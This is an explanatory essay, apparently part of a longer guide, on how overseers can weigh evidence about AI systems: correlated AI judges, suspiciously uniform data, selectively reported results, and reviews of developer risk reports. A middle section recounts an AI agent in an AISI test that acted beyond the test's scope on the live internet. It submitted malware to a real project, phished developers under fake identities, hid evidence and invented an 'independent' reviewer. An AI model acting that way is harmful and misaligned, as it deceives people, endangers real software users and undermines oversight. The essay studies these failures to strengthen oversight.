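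This happens at least partly because a judge that would make the same mistake will mark the wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, with judges overrating models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same provider, and underrating stronger ones. A developer that uses one of its models to grade another is therefore likely to get an inflated score, even if nobody intends it.

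Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The study doesn't establish why, and it covers only multiple-choice tests. If the trend has continued, the models that overseers would most like to use as judges are the least independent.

### Panels of AI judges

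Evaluators often ask several AI models to grade the same output, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

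All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Unanimous verdicts were still much more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63% of the time.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test with definite answers. Kohli estimates that comparable groups of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, assuming the people are interchangeable.

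Attempts to make the judges more independent did little. Rewording the instructions changed almost nothing, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.9. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. Removing any one of six judges from the panel improved its accuracy.

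Later results are similar, but somewhat more encouraging about panels. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online shopping, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Model family did matter in that study. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. The panel also outperformed each of its members, so a panel can be useful even when its members have low independence.

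Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, increased the panel to 32 judges and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes when they scored answers as right or wrong. When they measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, the same judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people. The effective number therefore depends on what the overseer wants to learn from the panel.

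Li and colleagues also improved small panels of the five or seven most accurate judges by replacing at most two members. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked fifteenth or lower. The new panels had more varied errors and were slightly more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the strong judges had been duplicating one another. An overseer needs a set of items with known answers to look for such swaps. The same check is worthwhile when AI models help to read transcripts, as they did in the review of the Hugging Face attack.

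### The invented reviewers

Judges are usually correlated by accident, but in July 2026 an AI agent deliberately faked independent support during a test by AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges inside simulated networks. To measure what the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, a combination that the public does not get. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

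The most serious case began when a Mythos 5 agent noticed that a software developer's email address used an internet domain that also appeared in records inside the test network, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's software would get it into its target. The developer maintained myNetwork, a program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and suggest changes to one another's projects. The agent opened an account as "miraholt31" and submitted a change containing hidden malware. It also emailed the maintainer and another developer under invented names. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* says the emails were meant to persuade them to approve the change.

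Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted the malware and posted a public warning. The agent denied the accusation and altered its code to hide the evidence. It then commented from a second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, that she had reviewed the code and seen nothing wrong. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that includes a summary of the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to post the comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

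The tactic nearly worked on Demir. In a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026), he said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about it, and both checks supported his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons". AISI found out on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped the runs within an hour and has found no resulting harm, but it says in several cases only human vigilance prevented the attacks from succeeding.

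The author, reviewer and correspondents who supported the change were all the same agent, so r was 1 and their effective number was one. That one source was also the party asking for approval. A maintainer who simply counted supporters and opponents would have seen several people in favour and one student against. Running the code was a much better check, because the result did not depend on what anyone said about it. Claude's opinion was useful but less independent, because Anthropic had built both Claude and the model behind the agent.

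The test runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Agents in later runs found and used these. AISI also says that most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. Mythos 5's 43 runs therefore don't count as 43 independent trials for estimating how often it behaves like this. AISI warns that it saw only a few events, under unusual conditions.

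### Counting origins instead of voices

The most useful check is to trace each source back to its origin. In the coverage of this incident, SC Media and Carrier Management both took their accounts of Demir's doubts from Reuters, while The Record and Willison worked from AISI's technical report. All four trace back to two main origins, AISI's records of the runs and Demir's own account, which Reuters compared with archived GitHub messages and emails from the time. A reader can use the archived messages to check parts of both stories without relying on AISI or on Demir's memory.

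The official investigations overlap as well. In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. AISI's paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), drew partly on simulated replays of the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues say that the two groups worked closely and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between teams that had never spoken. AISI was also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. New reviewers can catch a mistaken interpretation, but errors in the transcripts will affect everyone who relies on them.

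When the sources' origins are hard to trace, shared mistakes can reveal a common one. An overseer can give several graders a few items whose correct answers are already known, including some that are easy to get wrong, and check whether the graders make the same errors more often than expected by chance. A wrong date or misspelled name that appears in more than one written report is similar evidence. A shared error is weaker evidence of copying when it is one that independent sources would also tend to make. If separate sources that both err would choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio for copying in the earlier example drops from 30 to about 17. The absence of shared mistakes is weaker evidence of independence, since someone who invents several witnesses can give each a different mistake.

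The overseer can then count origins. Suppose nine AI judges rate a system as safe, a summary reports their verdicts, and three news articles repeat the summary. The summary and articles add no evidence of safety beyond the judges' verdicts, and if the judges resemble Kohli's, they count as about 2.2 independent votes. Nine more similar judges would add less than a fifth of a vote. A tester as accurate as one judge, but with errors unrelated to theirs, would add a full vote.

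Independence is easier to arrange before the evidence arrives than to establish afterwards. In SecurityBrief UK, a practitioner named Javed recommends that two people approve anything with real consequences, and that the second not be "someone who showed up alongside the request". He also advises slowing down when support arrives with a request, and checking through a channel the requester doesn't control, such as a phone number the reviewer already had. For an AI evaluation, this means that the overseer should choose the second reviewer, rather than leaving the choice to the developer or the system under test, and that this reviewer should record a verdict before seeing anyone else's.

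## Comparing results with the variation honest work produces

Accurate, independent sources should still differ slightly because each uses a different sample. An overseer can often calculate how much they should differ, and then ask how often honest work would produce results as close together as those reported.

### Ten evaluation runs

Suppose a developer reports ten runs of a safety test. In each run, the AI system answered 200 questions drawn afresh from a large pool, and its true pass rate across the pool is 80%. It won't pass exactly 160 questions every time, because some draws happen to be harder than others. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically fall from their average, is:

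√(pass rate × failure rate / number of questions) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

Scores such as 77%, 82.5% and 79% would therefore be normal. With only ten runs, the measured standard deviation may differ from 2.8 points, but it would be between 1.5 and 4.1 in about 95% of honest sets of ten.

Now suppose the ten reported scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. To find out how unusual that is, the overseer calculates:

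(number of runs − 1) × (observed standard deviation / expected standard deviation)² = 9 × (0.5 / 2.83)² = 0.28

Across honest sets of runs, this figure averages 9 and follows a chi-square distribution with nine degrees of freedom. There are nine because the overseer measures the ten scores from their own average, which leaves only nine independent deviations. About 2.5 in a million honest sets would produce a figure of 0.28 or less.

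The result depends heavily on the pass rate, because a system that almost always passes has little room to vary.

| True pass rate | Expected standard deviation | Chance that ten honest runs show 0.5 points or less |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8 points | about 2.5 in a million |
| 90% | 2.1 points | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 95% | 1.5 points | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 99% | 0.7 points | more than 1 in 10 |

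Several innocent explanations also predict a narrow spread, so 2.5 in a million is not the probability that the developer is honest.

### Innocent reasons for a narrow spread

The runs may have reused the same 200 questions. If so, their scores would differ only because the system can answer the same question differently each time. If the system always passes 158 of the questions, always fails 38 and has an even chance on each of the other four, its average is still 80%, but the standard deviation is only one question, or 0.5 points, so the suspicious result is what honest work would produce.

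The software may also have started every run from the same random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. With the same questions and the same seed, a model will often repeat its earlier answers. A cache can have the same effect, since it stores answers and returns them when the same questions come up again. Ten runs may then amount to one run reported ten times. Rounding can also hide variation. If the developer rounded each score to the nearest ten points, there would be a more than 40% chance that ten honest runs would all come out at 80%.

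The overseer can check for these causes by asking for the results on each question instead of the totals, then rerunning the test with new questions, new seeds and the cache switched off. If the developer described the original runs correctly, the new scores should be about as close together as the old ones. If the new scores spread out to about 2.8 points, the original runs differed from the description.

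Reviewers can also underestimate how much honest results vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model training, kept the data, settings and test questions the same and changed only the training seed. For a test of 1,000 questions, the usual margin for sampling error is 3.4 points either way, but the variation between training runs was about twice as large. So if a developer says it retrained the model before each test, a spread that only matches the formula above may be too narrow.

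### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel's results from the pea plants he grew and crossed between 1856 and 1863 were suspiciously close to the ratios his theory of heredity predicted. In one experiment, three-quarters of the seeds should have been round and the rest wrinkled. Of 7,324 seeds, 5,474 were round, only 19 fewer than predicted. Chance alone would typically have put the count off by about 37.

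One result that close is not odd. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher combined the experiments by squaring each deviation from the theory, dividing it by the average that chance would produce, and adding up the resulting numbers. With 84 degrees of freedom, the total should have been about 84, but it was 41.6. Fisher calculated that if Mendel's theory were true, honest repetitions of all the experiments would fit it this well only 7 times in 100,000. He concluded that most of the data "have been falsified so as to agree closely with Mendel's expectations". He didn't blame Mendel, and suggested that an assistant who knew what Mendel expected might have deceived him.

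Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, checked the calculation by simulating the experiments a million times, and got an even smaller probability of about 2 in 100,000. They also reviewed the argument that followed, which produced at least 50 papers between 1964 and 2007. Some writers rejected Fisher's method, but others refuted their objections. Still others looked for an innocent process that would reduce variation. Mendel might have stopped counting when the ratio looked right, or discarded plants he suspected of contamination with stray pollen. Some peas are also hard to classify, and Fisher himself had suggested as a student that Mendel might unconsciously have counted doubtful plants in the theory's favour.

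In 2008 Franklin and four colleagues, who had all written on the subject before, published *Ending the Mendel-Fisher Controversy*. According to Pires and Branco, the book dismissed all of Fisher's criticisms except that Mendel's data fit his theory too well. Two of its contributors, Edwards and Seidenfeld, had found that the data looked more as if someone had slightly adjusted the results than as if someone had removed the bad ones.

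Pires and Branco disagree, and propose that Mendel repeated some of the experiments that fitted badly and reported only the better result. They divide his data into 84 small experiments and calculate a p-value for each, which is the probability that chance would produce a deviation at least as large as the one Mendel reported. If the theory is true and the reporting complete, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. About eight of the 84 should then be below 0.1, but none are, and about 17 should be below 0.2, but only five are.

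In their model, the experimenter repeats any experiment whose p-value is below a threshold, α, and publishes whichever result is closer to the theory. The share of published p-values at or below x is then:

- x², if x is no greater than α
- (1 + α)x − α, if x is greater than α

The probability is squared because a poor result is published only if both attempts were poor. With a threshold of 0.2, only 4% of published p-values would be below 0.2, instead of 20%. The threshold that best fits Mendel's data is 0.201. An experimenter who followed this rule would repeat only about one experiment in five, and would get a total as low as Mendel's about one time in three. A rival model, in which the experimenter chooses at random which experiments to repeat, explains the total much less well.

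This shows that a modest habit could have produced the anomaly, but not that Mendel had it. Pires and Branco chose the threshold to fit the p-values that the model is meant to explain, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Mendel's paper supports them only in part. He mentions several further experiments without giving their results, and calls one of them only "fairly satisfactory". But when he repeated an experiment that had produced a ratio of 60 to 40 instead of the expected 2 to 1, he published both results.

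Mendel's laws were right, whatever he or an assistant did to the numbers, so an implausibly good fit does not prove a claim false.

### Similar where nobody needed similarity

Mendel knew from his theory what results to expect. In two more recent cases, the numbers were too close to one another, but this closeness gave no support to the researchers' hypotheses, which made an innocent explanation harder to find.

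In *Just post it*, Simonsohn (2012) describes how summary figures in the published papers of two psychologists, Lawrence Sanna and Dirk Smeesters, led him to suspect fabrication. Sanna and colleagues had reported that people behave more kindly when they are physically higher up. In one experiment, participants stood on a theatre stage, in the orchestra pit or at ordinary height, and then chose how much hot sauce another person would have to eat. The group averages ranged from about 40 grams to 86, but the standard deviations were nearly the same, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

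Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, with 15 people in each group. He assumed that the groups' true standard deviations were identical, which favours the researchers because real groups would probably differ. Only 1.3% of the simulations produced standard deviations as similar as the published ones. That alone would be a poor basis for an accusation, since about one honest experiment in 77 would look the same. But the paper contained two more experiments with unusually similar standard deviations, and only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers showed as much similarity across all three experiments taken together.

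In Smeesters's case the averages were too similar. He and a colleague had given a general-knowledge quiz to 12 groups of about 14 people, and expected six groups to do well and six badly. The six high averages ran from 11.43 to 12.07 correct answers, and the six low ones from 9.07 to 9.78. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced averages as close together.

Simonsohn had noticed the similarity before he designed the tests, which is a weakness. Any large set of numbers contains some unlikely pattern, so anyone who looks for one and then calculates its probability will find that it is very low. He therefore applied the same tests to other papers by the same researchers, where he had not already seen the pattern. In one of Sanna's papers, the chance of such similar standard deviations was less than 1 in 58 billion. Standard deviations varied much more in other authors' studies of the same kind,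 so the method of measurement did not cause the similarity.

He then obtained the raw data, which ruled out reporting errors and let him run different tests. In the quiz, too few people within each group had the same score. That pattern was nearly unrelated to the similarity of the averages, and none of 100,000 simulations showed both. In another of Smeesters's studies, people said how much they would pay for each of two nearly identical T-shirts. Those who offered more for one shirt tended to offer less for the other, a correlation of −0.67. When Simonsohn ran the same study himself, the correlation was +0.80.

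Smeesters told a university committee that he might have made coding mistakes and had excluded some participants who weren't paying attention. Simonsohn considered whether either could explain why the averages were so similar. Both would have made the averages less alike, because wrong answer keys add noise and excluding careless answers makes differences between averages easier to see. Smeesters and Lawrence Sanna, whose data Simonsohn had also questioned, resigned after investigations began.

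Testing an excuse in this way is more useful than making the p-value smaller. In a later article, *Fake Data*, Simonsohn (2014) points out that Mendel's figures are about as improbable as Smeesters's, but that there is reasonable doubt only in Mendel's case. Mendel wanted results close to his predictions, so dropping a few plants or repeating an experiment would have moved his data in the direction that Fisher found. Smeesters needed the low groups to differ from the high ones. He gained nothing from making the low groups resemble one another, and the usual ways of improving results would not have produced that resemblance. Similarly, if a developer explains ten nearly identical scores by saying that the grader was unreliable, the overseer should ask whether an unreliable grader would have made the scores more similar or more varied.

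### Carlisle's tests of clinical trials

John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, applied the same idea to medicine. A randomised trial assigns patients to groups by chance, and its report normally includes a baseline table comparing the groups' age, weight and other traits before treatment. Random assignment makes the groups similar, but chance differences remain, and their likely size can be calculated. If two groups of 50 people come from a population whose ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, the difference between their average ages will have a standard deviation of 2 years. The averages will fall within a tenth of a year of each other only about 4% of the time, so a long table of such matches would be suspicious.

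In 2012 Carlisle examined 168 trials by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. For 28 of the 33 baseline variables he tested, the published figures were inconsistent with chance, with a probability below 1 in 10^33 in the most extreme case. A later reanalysis that handled rounded averages better reduced the number of Fujii trials with probabilities below 1 in 100,000 from 24 to 12, but still found that his data as a whole differed from what chance would produce and from other authors' data. Klang and Olsson (2026) report in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* that Fujii has had 172 papers retracted.

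Carlisle next searched for such anomalies without starting from a suspect. *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017) covers 5,087 trials from eight journals. He calculated a single p-value for each trial, which was near one end of the scale if the trial's groups were too similar and near the other if they were too different. By chance, 10% of trials should fall within 0.05 of either end. The figure was 15.2% among unretracted trials and 43% among the 72 retracted ones.

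A stricter threshold of 1 in 10,000 flagged 8 of the 72 retracted trials and 82 of the 5,015 others. Retracted trials were therefore about seven times as likely to cross it, which is useful evidence but far weaker than a person might expect from "1 in 10,000". The threshold missed 64 of the retracted trials, and seven of the eight it caught were Fujii's. Journals retract papers for reasons other than fabrication, such as missing ethical approval, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well the test detects fabricated data.

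For 43 of the unretracted trials, the probability was below 1 in 10^15. Data that improbable can't be right as printed, but a misprint can produce such a number just as fraud can. Klang and Olsson found a reported body weight of 758 kg, which they corrected to 75.8. According to an editorial published alongside Carlisle's paper and quoted by Retraction Watch (2017), such anomalies suggest that a trial was "either not properly conducted or was inaccurately reported".

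### False alarms

Klang and Olsson applied Carlisle's method to 568 trials from every field of medicine, all indexed in February 2022. They found 26.2% of the trials at the two extremes, where chance would put 10%. Most of the excess came from trials whose groups were too different. The groups were too similar in 7.9% of trials, compared with an expected 5%.

Even that small excess may not be real. The method treats each row of a baseline table as separate evidence, but heavier people also tend to have larger waists and higher blood pressure. If two groups happen to have the same average weight, other rows will probably match too. When Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.4 between all the variables in a trial, the share of trials that looked too similar fell to 3.3%, below the expected level. Nobody knows the true correlations, and 0.4 between every pair may be too high. Confusing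 the standard deviation with the standard error, which is smaller, could explain another 9 of the 45 trials that looked too similar.

Barnett (2023), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, simulated honest trials to measure false alarms. An existing test, which checks whether a table's p-values are evenly spread, should wrongly flag about 5% of these trials. It flagged 44% when the data were skewed, as lengths of hospital stay are because a few patients stay far longer than the rest, 43% when averages were heavily rounded, and 32% when trials were small and had yes-or-no variables.

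Barnett built a more cautious test, which wrongly flagged only about 1% of the skewed tables as too similar. But when he made fake tables by copying half the figures from one group to the other, the new test caught only 16% of them, while the older test caught 95%. A flag from the new test is still stronger evidence, because the new test is about 16 times as likely to flag a fake table as an honest skewed one, while the older test is only about twice as likely. A test that misses most fabrication can therefore provide better evidence when it flags a table, but a clean result from it means little. A careful fabricator who adds realistic noise would pass either test.

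The new test flagged 3.6% of 2,245 published trials for having groups that were too similar. One turned out not to be a randomised trial. Its researchers had matched the two groups by age and sex, so the groups were bound to be alike. The report of another trial had proportions labelled as percentages, which made many of its figures look like zero. Some legitimate methods of assigning patients are also designed to balance the groups. Similarly, an AI developer might draw the same number of easy and hard questions for every run of an evaluation. The scores would then vary less than the simple formula predicts, for a reason the developer could explain and the overseer could verify.

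### From an anomaly to its cause

All these tests compare data with what a stated process, such as random assignment or fresh questions in every run, would produce. If the data are improbable enough under that process, and the test's assumptions hold, the overseer can conclude that the process did not produce them. Finding out what did, and who was responsible, requires other evidence.

Bernard Madoff's investment fund reported gains in almost every month for well over a decade, including months when the stock market fell sharply. His stated strategy involved holding shares in large companies, so its returns should have partly followed the market. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, repeatedly warned the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the strategy could not have produced such steady results. But the steadiness did not show what Madoff was doing instead. Markopolos thought Madoff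 might be trading illegally ahead of his other customers' orders, but considered it much more likely that the returns were fictitious. Madoff admitted in December 2008 that they were.

The person named on a piece of work may not be the person who altered it. Simonsohn found a few papers whose data suggested fabrication even though other papers by the same authors looked normal. He thought this could be coincidence, or a research assistant might have tampered with the data. He recommends contacting the authors privately, giving them time to respond, and taking any remaining suspicion only to a body responsible for investigating it. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a comment on a similar survey of spine-surgery trials, goes further and advises against inferring either fraud or its absence until someone has investigated.

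PREDIMED, a Spanish trial, tested whether a Mediterranean diet prevents heart attacks and strokes in 7,447 people at high risk. After Carlisle's 2017 paper raised the possibility of a problem, the researchers and the *New England Journal of Medicine* re-examined the trial and found errors in how participants had been assigned to groups. According to The Nutrition Source's *PREDIMED Study Retraction and Republication*, some participants had joined a relative's group without being randomly assigned. One of the 11 sites had assigned whole clinics, rather than individual patients, to a diet, and another seemed to have used its randomisation tables inconsistently.

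The journal retracted the paper in June 2018 and published a corrected version the same day. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the 1,588 people whose assignment was known or suspected to be faulty, the diet still appeared to reduce cardiovascular disease by about 30%. A spokeswoman for the journal told McCook (2018) that the evidence was "still strong, but not as strong as" evidence from a flawlessly randomised study.

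An overseer who sees ten scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points is in a similar position. If the true pass rate is near 80%, the overseer has good reason to reject the developer's claim that every run used 200 fresh questions. But the scores don't show whether an engineer left a cache on, the developer invented the runs, or the AI system wrote the scores itself. If the cause was a cache, one of the ten runs may still be a valid test, which the overseer can count once.

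## Judging evidence selected by an interested party

Results from independent checks can vary by a normal amount and still mislead if somebody chose which ones to show. Suppose a developer gives an overseer the results of ten safety checks, and the AI system passed all of them. A safe system passes each check 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 60% of the time. If the developer ran only those ten checks, the likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.6)^10, or about 58 to 1 in favour of safety.

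Now suppose the developer ran twenty checks and reported only ten passes. It could do this whenever the system passed at least ten of the twenty, which a safe system almost always does and an unsafe one does 87% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.87, or about 1.15 to 1, so the overseer learns almost nothing from the file even though every item in it is true.

Even one or two hidden checks make a large difference:

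| Checks the developer ran | Likelihood ratio for safety when it shows ten passes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 58 |
| 11 | 23 |
| 12 | 11 |
| 15 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.15 |

An overseer rarely knows for certain how the developer chose the results in the file. A 1% chance that the developer picked the ten passes from twenty checks lowers the ratio from 58 to 24, and a 10% chance lowers it to about 4.5. These figures assume that developers of safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to select results this way. Developers of unsafe systems have more reason to do so, which would lower the ratio further.

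The full record would usually help a developer whose system is safe. A safe system typically passes 18 of 20 checks, which favours safety by about 92 to 1 and is stronger evidence than passing 10 of 10. An unsafe system typically passes 12 of 20, which favours the conclusion that it is unsafe by about 500 to 1. The overseer should therefore ask how many checks the developer ran, when it decided to stop, and what rule it used to leave results out.

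### Conditioning on how someone chose the evidence

Yudkowsky (2007) makes the same point in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

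If the speaker chose those three flips before looking, each head doubles the odds and the probability is 89%. If the speaker always lists every head, the other seven flips were tails and the probability is 6%. If the speaker mentions three heads whenever there are at least three, the probability is 59%. The overseer has to update not just on the results but also on the fact that this speaker, following some rule, reported them.

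*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side has no reason to infer from an opponent's argument that more evidence for their side is being left out. Selection is more dangerous when a person hears only one side of an unfamiliar case. Courts try to prevent this by giving each side a motive to present what the other leaves out. In many AI evaluations only the developer presents evidence, so an overseer may need to appoint someone to look for failures.

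### What silence reveals

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that withholding evidence can reveal that it is unfavourable. Suppose every developer has a test score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally common, and developers can hide their scores but not falsify them. If nobody published, an overseer would assume that each developer had scored about 50. Developers with higher scores would then gain by publishing, which would leave the silent developers with an average of 25. Those above 25 would then publish too, and so on, until the overseer would assume that any silent developer had the lowest possible score. Economists call this process unravelling.

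Unravelling depends on strong conditions: the developer has the evidence, the overseer knows that it does, and publishing costs nothing. If the overseer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the developer never ran the test, unravelling stops at a score of about 24. Developers below that point can stay silent, and the overseer will treat them as if they had scored 24. If the overseer thinks the chance is even, unravelling stops at about 41. An overseer can make it much harder to hide low scores this way by asking directly whether the developer ran a particular test and what happened.

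Publishing often has drawbacks, so a missing result may not be a bad one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Reputation can also explain silence. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes research in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Restaurants with the best hygiene ratings also kept quiet about them, while those rated a little lower disclosed theirs to stand out from worse ones. Silence is therefore poor evidence against a party that has little to gain from disclosure.

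### Choosing the test instead of the results

A developer that reports every result honestly can still influence the overseer by choosing which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who designs an investigation and must by law report its full outcome. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions per 100 defendants, but the prosecutor wants as many as possible.

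The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and some of the innocent ones. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, it incriminates those 30 and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant then has an even chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts all 60, despite knowing exactly how the prosecutor chose the investigation.

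The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Following it produces 40 correct acquittals and 30 correct convictions per 100 defendants, but acquitting everyone would also be right 70 times in 100. If the judge insisted on 95% certainty before convicting, the same prosecutor could get only about 32 convictions per 100 defendants, and would need a much more accurate investigation to get them. An overseer can likewise push a developer toward more accurate tests by setting the required level of confidence before the developer designs them.

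The AI equivalent is a safety test that every safe system passes and many unsafe systems pass too. To detect this, the overseer needs to know how often unsafe systems pass, but the trials developers use to measure that can also be too easy. Anthropic cited trials in which auditors had caught models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected that the misbehaviour in those trials was so broad, common and easy to trigger that catching it was unsurprising. The trials therefore did little to show whether the auditors would catch misbehaviour that was rarer or better hidden.

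### Evidence that would have been easy to improve

Selected evidence can also lower the probability of the claim it supports. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, imagine a village museum that displays the villagers' evidence for animals that may live in a nearby forest. Nobody has looked for the dull animals, so an empty display case is little evidence that they don't exist. The Bigfoot case is full of blurry photographs, so many people must have looked for Bigfoot, yet none has brought back a sharp picture. Each new blurry photograph is further evidence that people have searched without getting a sharp one, which can make Bigfoot's existence less likely.

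Suppose half of all claims are true. Half of the claims are never studied, and each of the others gets one weak study and one strong study. Readers hear only about successes. A weak study succeeds 20% of the time if the claim is true and 5% if it is false, while a strong study succeeds 90% of the time if the claim is true and 1% if it is false. If readers hear nothing about a claim, the probability that it is true falls from 50% to 36%. If they hear only that a weak study succeeded, it falls to 29%, because the strong study must have failed. The weak study's success would have raised the probability to 80% if no strong study had been done.

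Chikina and Pegden prove a more general result, in which the amount of interest in a claim determines how many studies of each type people attempt. They assume that interest follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, and measure it by the expected number of strong studies. Let h be the chance that a study succeeds if the claim is true and m the chance if it is false, with subscripts w and s for weak and strong studies. Every additional weak success then lowers the probability of the claim if:

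variance of interest / average interest > (h_w − m_w) / (h_s m_w − h_w m_s)

With the success rates above, the right-hand side is 0.15/0.043, or about 3.5. The paper gives 3.7 because of an error in one term. Unlike the witnesses in Gunn's line-up, the studies don't have to be biased or share errors for this to happen.

This result holds only if readers don't see the failed studies. If they learn the outcome of every study, weak evidence is weakly favourable again. Chikina and Pegden also reject dismissing evidence whenever somebody can imagine something better, since that is always possible. They suggest that researchers explain what a stronger study would have required. An overseer can ask a developer the same thing. If a better test would have taken an afternoon and a good result would certainly have gone into the file, its absence is a reason for doubt, but much less so if the test would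 have taken six months.

### When completeness is a warning

A record with no gaps may also be suspicious, depending on how often honest work leaves gaps. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it scanned the training tasks for any that might reward the model for seeking power. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the scan failed to run on 4% of the tasks, a fact Anthropic disclosed in private correspondence. METR thought the gap added some uncertainty, but less after Anthropic had people check that the unscanned tasks looked no worse than the rest.

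Failures of this sort are ordinary. If each scan independently had a 4% chance of failing, 200 scans would all succeed only about once in 3,500 attempts, so a record of 200 flawless scans would need an explanation, though it could be an innocent one. Failures often come in batches, for example when a server goes down, which makes a flawless run more likely than it would be if failures were independent. An engineer may also have rerun the failed scans, in which case the software's own logs should still contain the first attempts.

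A file that answers questions nobody has asked is hard to judge, because careful engineers also keep complete files. Suppose 90% of fabricated files are this complete, and so are half of the files that honest, careful engineers keep. Such completeness is then only 1.8 times as likely in a fabricated file as in an honest one, and it raises a 1% chance of fabrication to 1.8%. But if only 5% of this team's honest files are this complete, the ratio is 18 and the chance rises from 1% to about 15%. It is therefore useful to compare the file with others from the same team, especially ones the team never expected an outsider to read.

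For similar reasons, courts are wary of records that a party made for litigation. A safety report is always written for a reader, so an overseer can't reject it on that ground, but can ask for older material to compare it with. In its 2025 review, METR used existing internal documents as well as answers that Anthropic wrote for the review. In one answer, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that gets lower rewards for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

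METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The request for details was more useful than the interview because it exposed an error, though that error may have been an honest mistake.

Admitting a flaw can reassure reviewers but also make them doubt a developer's other evidence. Anthropic privately told METR that one of its experiments on how well Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

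### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

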